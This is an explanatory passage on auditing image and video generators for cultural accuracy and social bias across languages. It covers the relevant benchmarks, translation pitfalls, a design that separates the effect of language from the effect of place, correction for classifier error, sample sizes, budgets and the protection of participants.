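### Does the video show the right gesture?

An audit can also check whether a video is culturally accurate. Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *CultureScore* that a standard measure of video quality gives the same score whether people greet each other with a namaste, pressing their palms together, or with a handshake. Their alternative measure covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

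The researchers took 981 scenes from CulturalFrames, the image benchmark, and divided each into identity (who appears), behavior (what they do) and context (where they are). They expanded the prompts with visual descriptions of all three. Gemini 3 Flash wrote yes-or-no questions about each scene, such as whether a kimono is wrapped left over right, and the researchers used a vision-language model to filter out inaccurate ones. Another model, Qwen3-VL, then watched the videos and answered the questions. The score is the average share of correct details:

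CultureScore = (identity + behavior + context) / 3

To check the results, 45 people from the nine countries other than Iran ranked the three generators' videos by cultural accuracy. A lower average rank means they judged the videos more accurate.

| Generator | Identity | Behavior | Context | CultureScore | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.94 |
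| LTX-2 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 2.39 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 1.66 |

All three generators did better on settings than on people or gestures. Wan 2.2's scores ranged from 48.5% for South Africa to 66.3% for China. Its scores for Poland and Chile were also below 50%, so the gap isn't simply between Western countries and the rest.

The human rankings cast doubt on the overall score, because people preferred Veo 3.1 Fast, which CultureScore placed last. Across individual videos, its correlation with human judgments was 0.25 for behavior, 0.21 for identity and 0.04 for context. Only the behavior result was statistically significant, and barely so. A general reward model using a single frame had a correlation of 0.22, so there is little evidence that analyzing movement brought the score closer to people's judgments.

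Some of the questions may be at fault. Participants considered 84% of the context questions relevant but only 69% of the behavior questions. In Japan, the figure for behavior questions was 44%. One sample question asked whether a woman's open-palmed gestures began at her elbows, a detail with no obvious connection to any culture.

The expanded prompts raised every score by 12 to 26 percentage points. According to the study's appendix, the software wrote its questions from those expanded prompts, so videos made from the short prompts lost points for details those prompts hadn't requested. The gain therefore doesn't measure the generators' existing knowledge of each culture.

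Rani and colleagues also removed the country from their prompts, changing "Indian women greeting people with Namaste" to "women greeting people with Namaste". Compared with the original short prompts, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points for LTX-2 and 4.7 for Veo. In LTX-2, the drop was largest for Iran (11.9 points) and very small for Canada and Chile. But people also use namaste outside India, so a video set in Nepal could lose points even though it would be a reasonable response to the prompt without "Indian".

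*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, tested seven generators on 1,000 prompts from 12 countries. Three raters from each country judged a sample covering 14 areas of culture, including food, greetings, weddings and religious practice. Veo 3.1 Fast scored 0.77 out of 1 for whether the requested cultural elements were correct, Wan 2.2 scored 0.49, and a newer version of LTX-2 scored 0.36. This order matches the CultureScore participants' rankings.

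The generators generally did better on buildings, clothes and food than on social practices and rituals. When a prompt asked for an Ethiopian making the sign of the cross, none of the generators in the published example showed the fingers pinched together correctly. For shogi, a Japanese board game, one generator produced something like chess, and another showed the right game with incorrect writing on the pieces.

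Han and colleagues had more success with an automatic judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for cultural elements correlated with human ratings at 0.63, not far below the 0.69 between human raters. Part of this agreement may come from the large differences in quality between the seven generators, which are easy to detect. Gemini also gave higher scores than people did, such as 0.92 instead of 0.77 for Veo. Its scores were lowest for countries such as Ethiopia and Malaysia, but if it misses more mistakes for those countries, the real gap between them and other countries is larger.

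### Bias in interaction and sound

A story can be demeaning even if its gestures are accurate. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* compared photos, storyboards and comics, and found the most biased results in comics. When a truck driver failed to help someone, the story showed confusion or incompetence, whereas an optometrist failed to help because of a busy schedule. Auditors who only counted who failed to help would miss this difference.

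*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) also examined 24 videos from Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. In one, Veo added canned laughter after a truck driver failed at a task. Without the sound, a viewer would see only a man making a mistake. The study shows that bias can appear in sound, but 24 videos are too few to show how often it does.

*When Cultures Move* (2026) generated 972 videos with people, actions and places from China, the United States and Romania. Generators were much worse at combining elements from different cultures than at keeping to one, so a model that passes a separate test for each country may still fail to show a Romanian dance in a Chinese city.

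The main studies measure different parts of what video adds:

| Study | Gestures and interaction | Changes over time | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | No | No, because it averages the frames | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Not scored, though prompts name actions | Stability of gender and ethnic labels | No |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes | Order of movements | No, and raters had to ignore it |
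| Han and colleagues | Yes | Steps in a ritual | Music, chanting and performance sounds |

The one benchmark that includes sound scores it only for events such as weddings and concerts. Human raters gave scores between 0.59 and 0.70 to the three generators with sound that Han and colleagues classed as proprietary. Gemini's ratings agreed less with human ratings on sound (0.43) than on cultural elements. None of these studies checks whether generators give doctors and cleaners different accents.

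Automatic judges may be particularly unreliable for that task. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu and Mitra (2026) tested five speech models in English, Spanish and Mandarin by pairing male and female voices with stereotyped passages. When asked for the speaker's gender, every model relied on the words instead of the voice. The worst model was wrong in 90% of cases where the words and the voice conflicted. A judge like this could label a woman explaining an engine as a man, and so report a stereotype that isn't in the video.

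A speaker's accent or face can also affect a model used as a judge. *VIBE* (2026) found that audio models' responses changed with the speaker's accent and gender. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) paired the same audio with different lip-synced faces and found that the transcripts varied with the face's ethnicity and gender. Auditors checking whether speech is clear should therefore have people listen to it without the picture.

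### Video prompts in other languages

No published audit of social bias in video generators seems to use prompts in languages other than English. The closest test, *Can You Count to Nine?* (2025), measured counting by prompting generators in English, Spanish and Chinese for a given number of objects. Sora and Pika did best in English, most models did worst in Spanish, and Dreamina refused Spanish prompts. These models are now old, but the results suggest that misunderstood prompts could distort a multilingual video audit, as they distorted some gender scores in MAGBIG.

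Several methods for auditing image generators can be used for video with little change. Holtermann and colleagues paired each prompt language with nationalities that don't match it. They also used the same starting noise for every language, which would work for video wherever the service lets users set the noise. Auditors can also check for hidden prompt revision and calculate margins of error. With 30 videos per prompt, as in VEAT, the margin of error for a 50% share is about 18 percentage points.

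Tests of the text encoder also apply to video generators. *FAIRT2V* (2026) generated 100 videos for each of 16 occupations and found that the gender split closely followed associations already present in the encoded prompt. Its prompts described each person as "working". Sun and colleagues found that this word produced more male-associated videos in Sora, so a translated audit would need to check whether the equivalent word has the same effect.

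Scores based on CLIP need more care. VEAT averages a video's frames, which gives the same result if the video runs backwards, so it can't detect a gesture performed in the wrong order. It does have the advantage of not needing translated text, because it compares videos only with other videos. Multilingual versions of CLIP, which an auditor might use to compare a video with a Hindi prompt, carry biases of their own. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that adapting CLIP to more languages consistently strengthened its stereotypes, most of all in languages with little training data or with grammatical gender.

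Auditing speech in generated videos needs new methods. An auditor would have to record which language the characters speak, whether it matches the prompt or the setting, and which accents go with which roles. Some languages also express rank in their grammar. Hindi has three words for "you", ranging from intimate to respectful. A video could show a landlord and a tenant as equals while one uses a less respectful "you" than the other, and an auditor who doesn't understand Hindi would miss the difference.

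## How can a multilingual, cross-cultural audit be built?

Suppose a team wants to know how an image generator portrays people at work when users write in Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese or Arabic. It picks 20 occupations, including doctor, nurse, teacher, judge, driver and cleaner. The team has to choose its questions, write the prompts, check that the generator understands them, generate and label the pictures, and report each language separately. Arabic is an official language of more than 20 countries, so the team also has to choose one, in this case Egypt, the most populous.

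### Local questions

A translated list of occupations makes results comparable across languages, but it covers only questions that make sense everywhere, so each country also needs its own. In India, the team could test whether a surname linked to an oppressed caste affects whether a person is shown teaching or sweeping. In Brazil, it could test whether doctors look white while domestic workers look brown or Black. In Egypt, it could count how often office workers appear in front of pyramids, and check whether women in professional jobs appear both with and without headscarves.

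Auditors can find local subjects in reference works. *CulturalFrames* gave GPT-4o paragraphs from the Cultural Atlas, a guide to customs and attitudes, and asked for two prompts of under 15 words based on each. Annotators in several countries then checked the prompts. This method produces many prompts quickly, but the Cultural Atlas is meant to inform Australians about migrants, and a guide for outsiders will probably cover weddings and greetings better than the inequalities that people argue about at home.

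It is safer to have people in each country write some prompts from scratch in their own language. Ten such prompts per language would be enough to include jobs that have no good English name, such as the Brazilian *diarista* (a domestic worker paid by the day) or the Egyptian *bawab* (a doorman who often lives in the building).

The same people should choose the local labels, and they should include members of the groups the labels describe. A Brazilian panel could start from the census categories, but Egypt has no equivalent list. A panel of upper-caste Indians might not think of caste. Urman and colleagues say they do not speak for the 31 contexts in their benchmark, and they argue that deciding what a fair portrayal should contain requires working with the communities shown.

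### Translating the shared core

The 20 shared occupations, by contrast, need translations without added local detail, because any that a translator adds will look like an effect of the language. Lyu and colleagues set useful rules for this. Translations had to sound natural, keep the original meaning and level of detail, and leave unspecified whatever the English prompt did not specify. Translators also could not adapt the scene to the local culture.

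Grammar makes the last rule hard to follow:

| English | Hindi | Brazilian Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | *doktar* (man or woman) | *médico* / *médica* | *tabib* / *tabiba* |
| teacher | *shikshak* / *shikshika* | *professor* / *professora* | *mudarris* / *mudarrisa* |
| driver | *draivar* (man or woman) | *motorista* (the article shows gender) | *sa'iq* / *sa'iqa* |

Hindi has a neutral word for "doctor", but its verbs usually agree with the subject, so "a doctor is working" would mark the doctor as male or female. The team therefore uses short prompts without verbs. It uses the usual generic form for the main test and adds the feminine form and a neutral description, as in MAGBIG.

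Even reviewed translations can change more than the person's gender. In MAGBIG's published Arabic examples, the masculine prompt for "insurance agent" describes a representative of an insurance company, while the feminine one describes a female worker at an insurance company. The feminine prompt for "dental assistant" also makes the dentist a woman. If the pictures for these pairs differ, the change in job description may be a cause as well as the change in gender.

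### What translation errors did to one benchmark

The best evidence on translation errors comes from CoCo-CroLa, a test of whether generators can depict the same everyday nouns when prompted in different languages. Saxon and Wang (2023, *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*) translated 193 English nouns into six other languages, using several commercial translation systems and a multilingual dictionary database. Their main score is the average similarity between the pictures generated for a translated word and those generated for the English word, where 1 means identical.

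A year later, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation?*, had proficient speakers check three of the languages. The speakers questioned 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. Some of their objections were matters of taste, but other translations were wrong. The Spanish word given for "kid" meant a young goat. In Japanese, "teacher" and "doctor" were both translated as *sensei*, so an occupational audit using this list would have tested the same prompt twice and reported the results as two jobs.

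The researchers then generated new pictures from the corrected words. These are some of the changes in the score for AltDiffusion, the multilingual model in the test:

| English word | Original translation | Replacement | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tent (Spanish) | A word that usually means "shop" | Camping tent | +0.35 |
| suit (Chinese) | "To fit" | A suit of clothes | +0.32 |
| table (Chinese) | A table of data | A piece of furniture | +0.20 |
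| bike (Japanese) | Motorcycle | Bicycle | +0.02 |
| field (Japanese) | A field of study | A rice paddy | −0.05 |
| men (Chinese) | Men | "Many people" | −0.41 |

AltDiffusion seemed unable to depict a tent or a suit when prompted with the wrong words, but the corrections showed that it could. However, 9 of the 24 Japanese replacements in the published list lowered its score, and some replacements were themselves questionable. For example, "many people" loses the meaning of "men", and "rice paddy" turns an ordinary field into an East Asian one.

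Correcting translations helped only where the model had learned the language. In AltDiffusion, the improvement in the images correlated with how much closer the new translation was to the English word in meaning, at about 0.73 in Japanese and Chinese and 0.90 in Spanish. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained mainly on English captions, the correlations were only 0.12 for Japanese and 0.02 for Chinese. A fair test therefore needs correct prompts, but they can't make up for a language the model never learned.

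These results support translating each occupation inside a sentence, because a single word gives the software too little context. Two native speakers should review every prompt separately, since one person's correction can introduce a new error. Agreement between two automatic sources is weaker protection. The mistake of translating "rock" as rock music appeared in both Japanese and Hebrew, probably because both translations came from linked entries in the same database. When two translations are equally good, the team should test both. If the pictures differ a lot, the result depends too much on word choice to describe the language as a whole.

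People also need to look at the pictures. The bicycle correction barely changed the score because the software could hardly distinguish a bicycle from a motorcycle.

### Checking that the generator understands

Before measuring bias, the team must check whether the generator can draw each occupation when prompted in each language. For every occupation, two people from the country look at 20 pictures without seeing the prompt and choose the job from the list of 20. The team sets a pass mark in advance, such as 80% correct. If an occupation fails, the team reports it as "not understood" and gives no bias score, because random faces can look like a fair mix.

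The team also generates ten pictures from each feminine job title. If a generator produces pictures of men for *médica*, it is not responding to the word's gender, and the results for *médico* will be hard to interpret.

When a generator doesn't respond to the noun in a prompt, the result can look like a cultural stereotype. When Saxon and Wang asked DALL-E 2 for an eye in Hebrew, it produced desert or Mediterranean scenery, and several models drew vaguely Israeli landscapes whatever the noun. An auditor who saw only the pictures for "farmer" could mistake this for a stereotype about farmers. To detect such failures, Saxon and Wang also measured how similar the pictures for each noun were to those for all the others. If a generator's pictures of judges and drivers look alike when the prompts are in Arabic, the occupation has had little effect on the output.

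Their main score is less suitable for this audit because it uses the English pictures as the standard. If a Hindi prompt produced a realistic Indian classroom, the picture would lose points for differing from the English one.

### Separating language from place

If the pictures for a Hindi prompt about India differ from those for a plain English prompt, either the language or the country could be responsible. A two-by-two design varies them independently:

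| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | a photo of a teacher | a photo of a teacher in India |
| Hindi | The same words in Hindi | The same words in Hindi, including "in India" |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| English and Hindi, no country | The effect of the language, including any guess about the country that the generator bases on it |
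| English with and without India | The effect of naming the country |
| English and Hindi, both naming India | The effect of the language once the country is fixed, including grammar and any translation errors |
| Hindi with and without India | What a Hindi speaker gains or loses by naming the country |

Invented results for "teacher" show how to read the design:

| | English | Hindi | English, India named | Hindi, India named |
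|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizably Indian setting | 5% | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Women | 60% | 45% | 50% | 35% |

Prompting in Hindi raises the share of Indian settings by 55 percentage points when the prompt names no country, but has no effect when the prompt names India. The generator seems to infer the country from the language. Hindi also lowers the share of women by 15 points whether or not the prompt names India, so an inferred country can't be the reason. The masculine form *shikshak* might be, and the feminine and neutral prompts would help to test that.

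A single number, the interaction, summarizes the contrast:

Interaction = (language effect with the country named) − (language effect without it)

The interaction is 0 − 55 = −55 points for the setting and −15 − (−15) = 0 for women. An interaction near zero means that language and place act separately. If the team had compared only plain English prompts with Hindi prompts about India, it would have seen the share of women fall by 25 points, but not that 15 came from the language and 10 from the country.

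Lyu and colleagues used a larger version of the design, with 14 combinations of language and country, including deliberate mismatches such as a Chinese prompt for a scene in the United States. Adding "United States" to English prompts changed none of their value scores by more than 0.06 on average, far less than replacing the United States with China did. This suggests that English prompts without a country already produced something close to an American default. The audit team could test the same thing for occupations by adding English prompts that name the United States.

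The design needs adjusting for each language. English is widely used in India, so an English prompt naming India may not come from a foreigner. In Portuguese, naming Brazil also rules out Portugal and Angola. In all three languages, a language model might revise the prompt and add a country that it left out, so the team should save any revised prompts or switch revision off where the service allows it.

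### How labeling errors create a false difference

The team then labels the pictures, using software for the simple visible features and local people for the rest. Suppose that half of the figures are women in both India and Brazil, but that the classifier recognizes Indian women less often, perhaps because it learned from few pictures of them:

| | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 50% | 50% |
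| Women whom the classifier labels as women | 80% | 95% |
| Men whom the classifier labels as men | 95% | 95% |
| Measured share of women | 42.5% | 50% |

In India, the classifier correctly labels 80% of the women (40% of all figures) and mislabels 5% of the men as women (2.5% of all figures), so it counts 42.5% of all figures as women. The generator produces the same share of women for both countries, but the audit shows a gap of 7.5 points.

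Such errors can be larger than the improvements in fairness that studies report. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label thousands of generated faces and compared their labels with those from software. A classifier with about 97% accuracy still misjudged one generator's gender split by 4.98% of its true value. With CLIP as the classifier and Stable Diffusion as the generator, the error reached 9.14%. Some published improvements in fairness were only 0.32% to 2.35%. When the researchers corrected for the classifier's known error rates, the two errors fell to 0.62% and 0.05%.

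A standard correction comes from medical statistics, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. It uses the classifier's sensitivity (the share of women it labels as women) and specificity (the share of men it labels as men):

True share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

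For India this gives (0.425 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.50, which is correct.

Differences between prompts within a country are also multiplied by the denominator. If the classifier's error rates are the same for two prompts in India, a true difference of 20 points between them shrinks to 0.75 × 20 = 15 measured points. Equal error rates also mean that misclassification doesn't create a difference where none exists.

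### The local validation sample

To estimate the two error rates, people from each country have to label a sample of that country's pictures. The size of this sample affects the margin of error:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/w + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m] / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the measured share of women among n pictures, t is the corrected share, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The validation sample contains w women and m men. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that matter mainly for small samples.) With 20 occupations and 100 pictures of each, n is 2,000 for each combination of language and country. The Indian example then gives:

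| Pictures that people label, half of them of women | Estimated share of women | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None, so no correction | 42.5% | ±2.2 points |
| 200 | 50% | ±6.6 points |
| 400 | 50% | ±5.1 points |
| 800 | 50% | ±4.1 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest range, but that range excludes the true value. Generating more pictures would only narrow it around the wrong value. In this example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, so extra labels would help most on pictures of women.

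The correction can fail when the classifier is inaccurate or when its accuracy is estimated from too few labels. If a classifier recognized 55% of women and 60% of men, the denominator would be 0.15, and the formula would multiply any sampling error nearly sevenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalog were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labels.

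The sample also has to resemble the pictures it is used to correct. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger sample doesn't fix a mismatch. The team should therefore draw pictures at random from all the conditions for a country until it has enough men and women. If few of the pictures show women, the team should not add extra ones from the explicitly feminine prompts. Those women may look more conventionally feminine, which would make the classifier seem more accurate than it is. The people labeling the pictures should not see the classifier's answers, which could influence theirs.

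### Sample size

With 100 pictures for each occupation, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 14 points. If prompting in Hindi lowers the share of women among a generator's teachers from 60%, the team can detect a drop to 40% but not a drop to 50%. Detecting a 10-point change in a single occupation would take about 200 pictures in each condition. The average over all 20 occupations has a margin of about 3 points before any correction, but that margin applies only to these 20. To generalize to other occupations, the team would have to resample the occupations, as Lyu and colleagues did with their scenes.

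Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. If the team makes one comparison for each of 20 occupations in three languages, about three of the 60 comparisons will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The team should name its main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

### Cost

The plain English prompts can serve all three languages, so the design needs ten conditions instead of twelve. That makes 10 × 20 × 100 = 20,000 pictures per generator. The feminine prompts add 600 and the locally written ones 3,000, for a total of 23,600.

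Audit costs can grow quickly. Friedrich and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running MAGBIG on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost over $30,000, for 726,000 images at about four cents each. Saeed and colleagues spent $1,980 on GRAMVIS, including $1,780 to generate images at April 2025 prices of four to eight cents each. (They mention 9,600 images next to this figure, but the amount only fits the 28,800 they report elsewhere.) Singh and colleagues' caste study quoted similar prices in December 2025. The budget below uses the range of four to eight cents, which a team should replace with the provider's current price. The hourly wages and working times are assumptions.

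| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from two generators | 47,200 at 4 to 8 cents | $1,900 to $3,800 |
| Translation and review | Two people per language, 10 hours each at $40 an hour | $2,400 |
| Labels and checks of understanding | 6,000 judgments of 20 seconds each at $20 an hour | $670 |
| Local panels | 12 people per country at $300 each | $10,800 |
| Total | | About $15,800 to $17,600 |

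The $300 matches what Qadri and colleagues paid their participants. Paying people makes up about four-fifths or more of the total cost, so cheaper image generation would not make this audit much cheaper.

### What to cut first

A team with less money should first drop the second generator, which saves $900 to $1,900 and doesn't affect the results for the other one. Next it could drop some occupations. Cutting the pictures per occupation from 100 to 50 saves more, but raises the margin of error for a single share from 10 to 14 percentage points.

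Halving the local panels would save $5,400, more than either of those cuts, but it would leave six people per country, so one person's opinion could change a result. Dropping a language would save about as much, $5,200 to $5,800, and two languages with proper checks are more useful than three without them. The team should also keep all four conditions of the two-by-two design, because the interaction can't be calculated if any are missing.

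### Protecting and paying participants

Participants in the audit look at pictures that may insult them, and sometimes discuss caste, religion or race with strangers. The team should tell them in advance what kinds of pictures they will see, and let them skip any picture or leave without losing their pay. Pay should cover training and discussion as well as labeling. In a panel of 12, a published age, city and caste could identify someone, so the team should report such details only in broad groups. People from an oppressed group may speak more freely in a session of their own.

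Publishing the images can spread the stereotypes that the auditors criticize. Urman and colleagues released their prompts, revised texts and code but not the images, which reduces the harm but prevents others from checking the labels. A compromise is to share the images with researchers who agree not to republish them.

### Repeating the audit

An audit describes a generator as it was on the test dates. Saeed and colleagues warn that their results apply to models as they were in April 2025, and that updates may change the results. A provider can also replace the language model that revises prompts while the image model keeps the same name. The team should record the date, the version and all the settings, and repeat the test after each announced update and at regular intervals in between.

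A smaller repeat audit can use only the local-language prompts that name no country. This takes 6,000 pictures per generator and costs $240 to $480 at the same prices. It would detect a change of a little over 3 percentage points in the average measured share of women for each language. If that share changes, the team can run the full design to find out why.

The labeling software changes too, so a team that switches to a newer classifier should use it to relabel the old pictures. Otherwise, the team won't know whether the generator or the classifier caused a difference in the results. It also needs a new validation sample if the figures in the new generator's pictures look different. The team could publish half of its prompts so that others can repeat the audit, and keep the other half private. If a later version of the generator improves only on the published half, the developer has probably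 tuned it to those prompts.
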